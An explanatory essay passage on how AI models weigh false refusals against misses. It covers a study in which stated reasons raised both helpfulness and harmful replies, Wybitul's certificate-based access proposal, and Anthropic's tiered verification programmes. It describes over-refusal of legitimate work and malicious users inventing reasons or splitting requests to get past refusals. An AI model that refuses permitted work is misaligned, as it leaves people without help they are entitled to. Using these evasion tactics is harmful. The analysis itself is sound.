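The last column makes putting off a decision look better than it is. A forager who never comes back to the yellow berries goes without them, just as if the forager had judged them all poisonous. Similarly, someone whose request a model leaves pending forever gets no more help than if the model had refused. Putting off a decision removes false alarms only if new evidence arrives in the meantime, such as the opinion of a friend who knows about berries.

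A language model can gather more evidence by asking why the person wants the information, but the person may lie. Suppose the model asks all 1,000 people and answers everyone who gives a good reason, including all 980 harmless people. If 10 of the 20 malicious people invent a good reason, there are 10 misses and no false alarms. With a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 980 false alarms to 490, so asking is worthwhile if being asked is less than about half as bad as being refused. If 18 of the 20 lie, the total falls only to 882, and asking is worthwhile only if being asked is less than a tenth as bad as being refused.

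*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when users give true, innocent reasons for requests that sound harmful. It used 398 such requests. For example, someone asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course. A language model played the user in thousands of conversations with 14 other models. For each request, the researchers had a checklist of harmless information that the user needed, averaging about 18 items.

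The table compares the first reply with whole conversations in which the user explained their purpose at least once.

| Model | Needed information provided | Conversations with a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% → 50% | 8% → 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% → 53% | 6% → 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38% → 75% | 8% → 27% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% → 75% | 9% → 65% |

All 14 models became more helpful, and all 14 gave harmful replies in more conversations. Part of both increases comes from counting several replies instead of one. Conversations without an explanation also became more helpful and more harmful, but less so. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B ended up providing the same share of the needed information but gave harmful replies at very different rates, so a given increase in help did not bring a fixed increase in harm.

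When a user had just explained their purpose, models' replies contained 16 percentage points more of the needed information than the model's average reply, but when the user only objected to a refusal, they contained 7 points less than average.

The simulated users explained themselves without being asked, and every explanation was true. A liar could type the same words and would get the same replies. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can remove many false alarms, but it doesn't show how many misses would result from trusting liars in the same way.

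### Checking who is asking

A biosafety certificate is much harder to fake than a stated reason for a request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving models access to this kind of evidence. One of its examples is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system and has split that request into several innocent-looking ones.

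Under the proposal, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a check for each. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. Protocols for gene editing might require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. When the model produced an answer in a restricted category, the system would verify that the user had passed the check. If the user had not, the system could refuse and explain which check was missing. In doubtful cases, it could answer and keep a more detailed record.

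This would give the model some ability to separate people who send identical text. Suppose that 70% of the 980 harmless people and one of the 20 malicious people hold the right certificate. A model that answers only certificate holders refuses 294 harmless people and misses one malicious person. Its sensitivity rises from zero to about 2.2.

Whether harmless people gain or lose access depends on what the model did before verification was required. If it refused everyone, 686 harmless people gain access and none lose it, but if it answered everyone, 294 lose access. Wybitul argues that verification is a strict improvement when developers require it only for requests they would otherwise refuse, provided that it keeps out nearly all malicious users.

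Verification can even make it right to refuse these people when it was previously right to answer them. Suppose a developer thinks a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm. If it can't tell people apart, it should answer everyone, because only 2% are malicious. Once it can check certificates, the group without one includes 19 of the 20 malicious people, so the chance that someone in that group is malicious rises to 6%, and the developer should refuse them. The weighted total of errors falls from 600 to 324, but nearly all of what remains falls on the people who can't get a certificate.

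Wybitul argues that even if a badly designed system required verification for everything about pathogens, most users would face little inconvenience, because only about 0.85% of queries would be affected. To get this estimate, Wybitul took a million anonymized conversations with Claude, which Anthropic had grouped by topic, and added up the share in topics whose descriptions contained fragments such as "virus", "infect" or "neuro", excluding some false matches. Wybitul compares this with a filtering system that wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries.

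Wybitul treats 0.85% as an upper bound, since a real system would restrict far fewer queries than this figure counts. But the dataset covers only the free and Pro versions of Claude, so it may underrepresent professional biologists. A keyword search can also miss relevant topics with unexpected names. The figure is an average over all queries, and a virologist might need verification for most of a day's work.

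Wybitul acknowledges two other drawbacks. The system would link people's real identities to what they asked, so a leak could expose them and a government could use the records for surveillance. Some countries also don't issue the certificates it would rely on, which could shut out legitimate researchers. Wybitul suggests privacy-preserving monitoring for the first problem and temporary manual approval for the second. Wybitul proposes the system but does not test it.

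### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic runs a system of this general kind with the two versions of its most capable model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, the version with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic's experience with biology shows what better training could do before a classifier is given more information. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026, it updated the biology classifier with more detailed rules, which reduced these blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests without any new information about users. The dual-use requests it still blocks include professional research in virology and toxicology. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the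 pathogen it protects against. Anthropic said it would develop access for trusted researchers doing such work, and it has since opened a verification programme for the life sciences.

The requirements are stricter than a quick identity check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access for security work.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
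|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations only | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized tests of critical infrastructure | Organizations only | None |

An individual needs a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic generally keeps data from everyone in the programme to watch for misuse, although some organizations are exempt. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 30 days as the default retention period for that model.

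These checks should remove many false alarms for an established testing firm, though they require paperwork, some loss of privacy and a wait. They don't help an honest tester who works alone and needs to write exploits, because individuals can't apply for that level. Firms registered for less than a year are also ineligible unless they have a recognized accreditation, membership or public credit for finding a flaw. These false alarms come from the programme's rules, so Anthropic could remove some of them by accepting other evidence, such as client references, from the people and firms it now turns away.

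Verification also gives more information about who someone is than about what they will do on a particular day. An approved employee may turn malicious, or a thief may take over the account. Anthropic therefore keeps some safeguards at every level, forbids activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, and refuses any request with stated malicious intent. It warns that approved users may still have some permitted work blocked.
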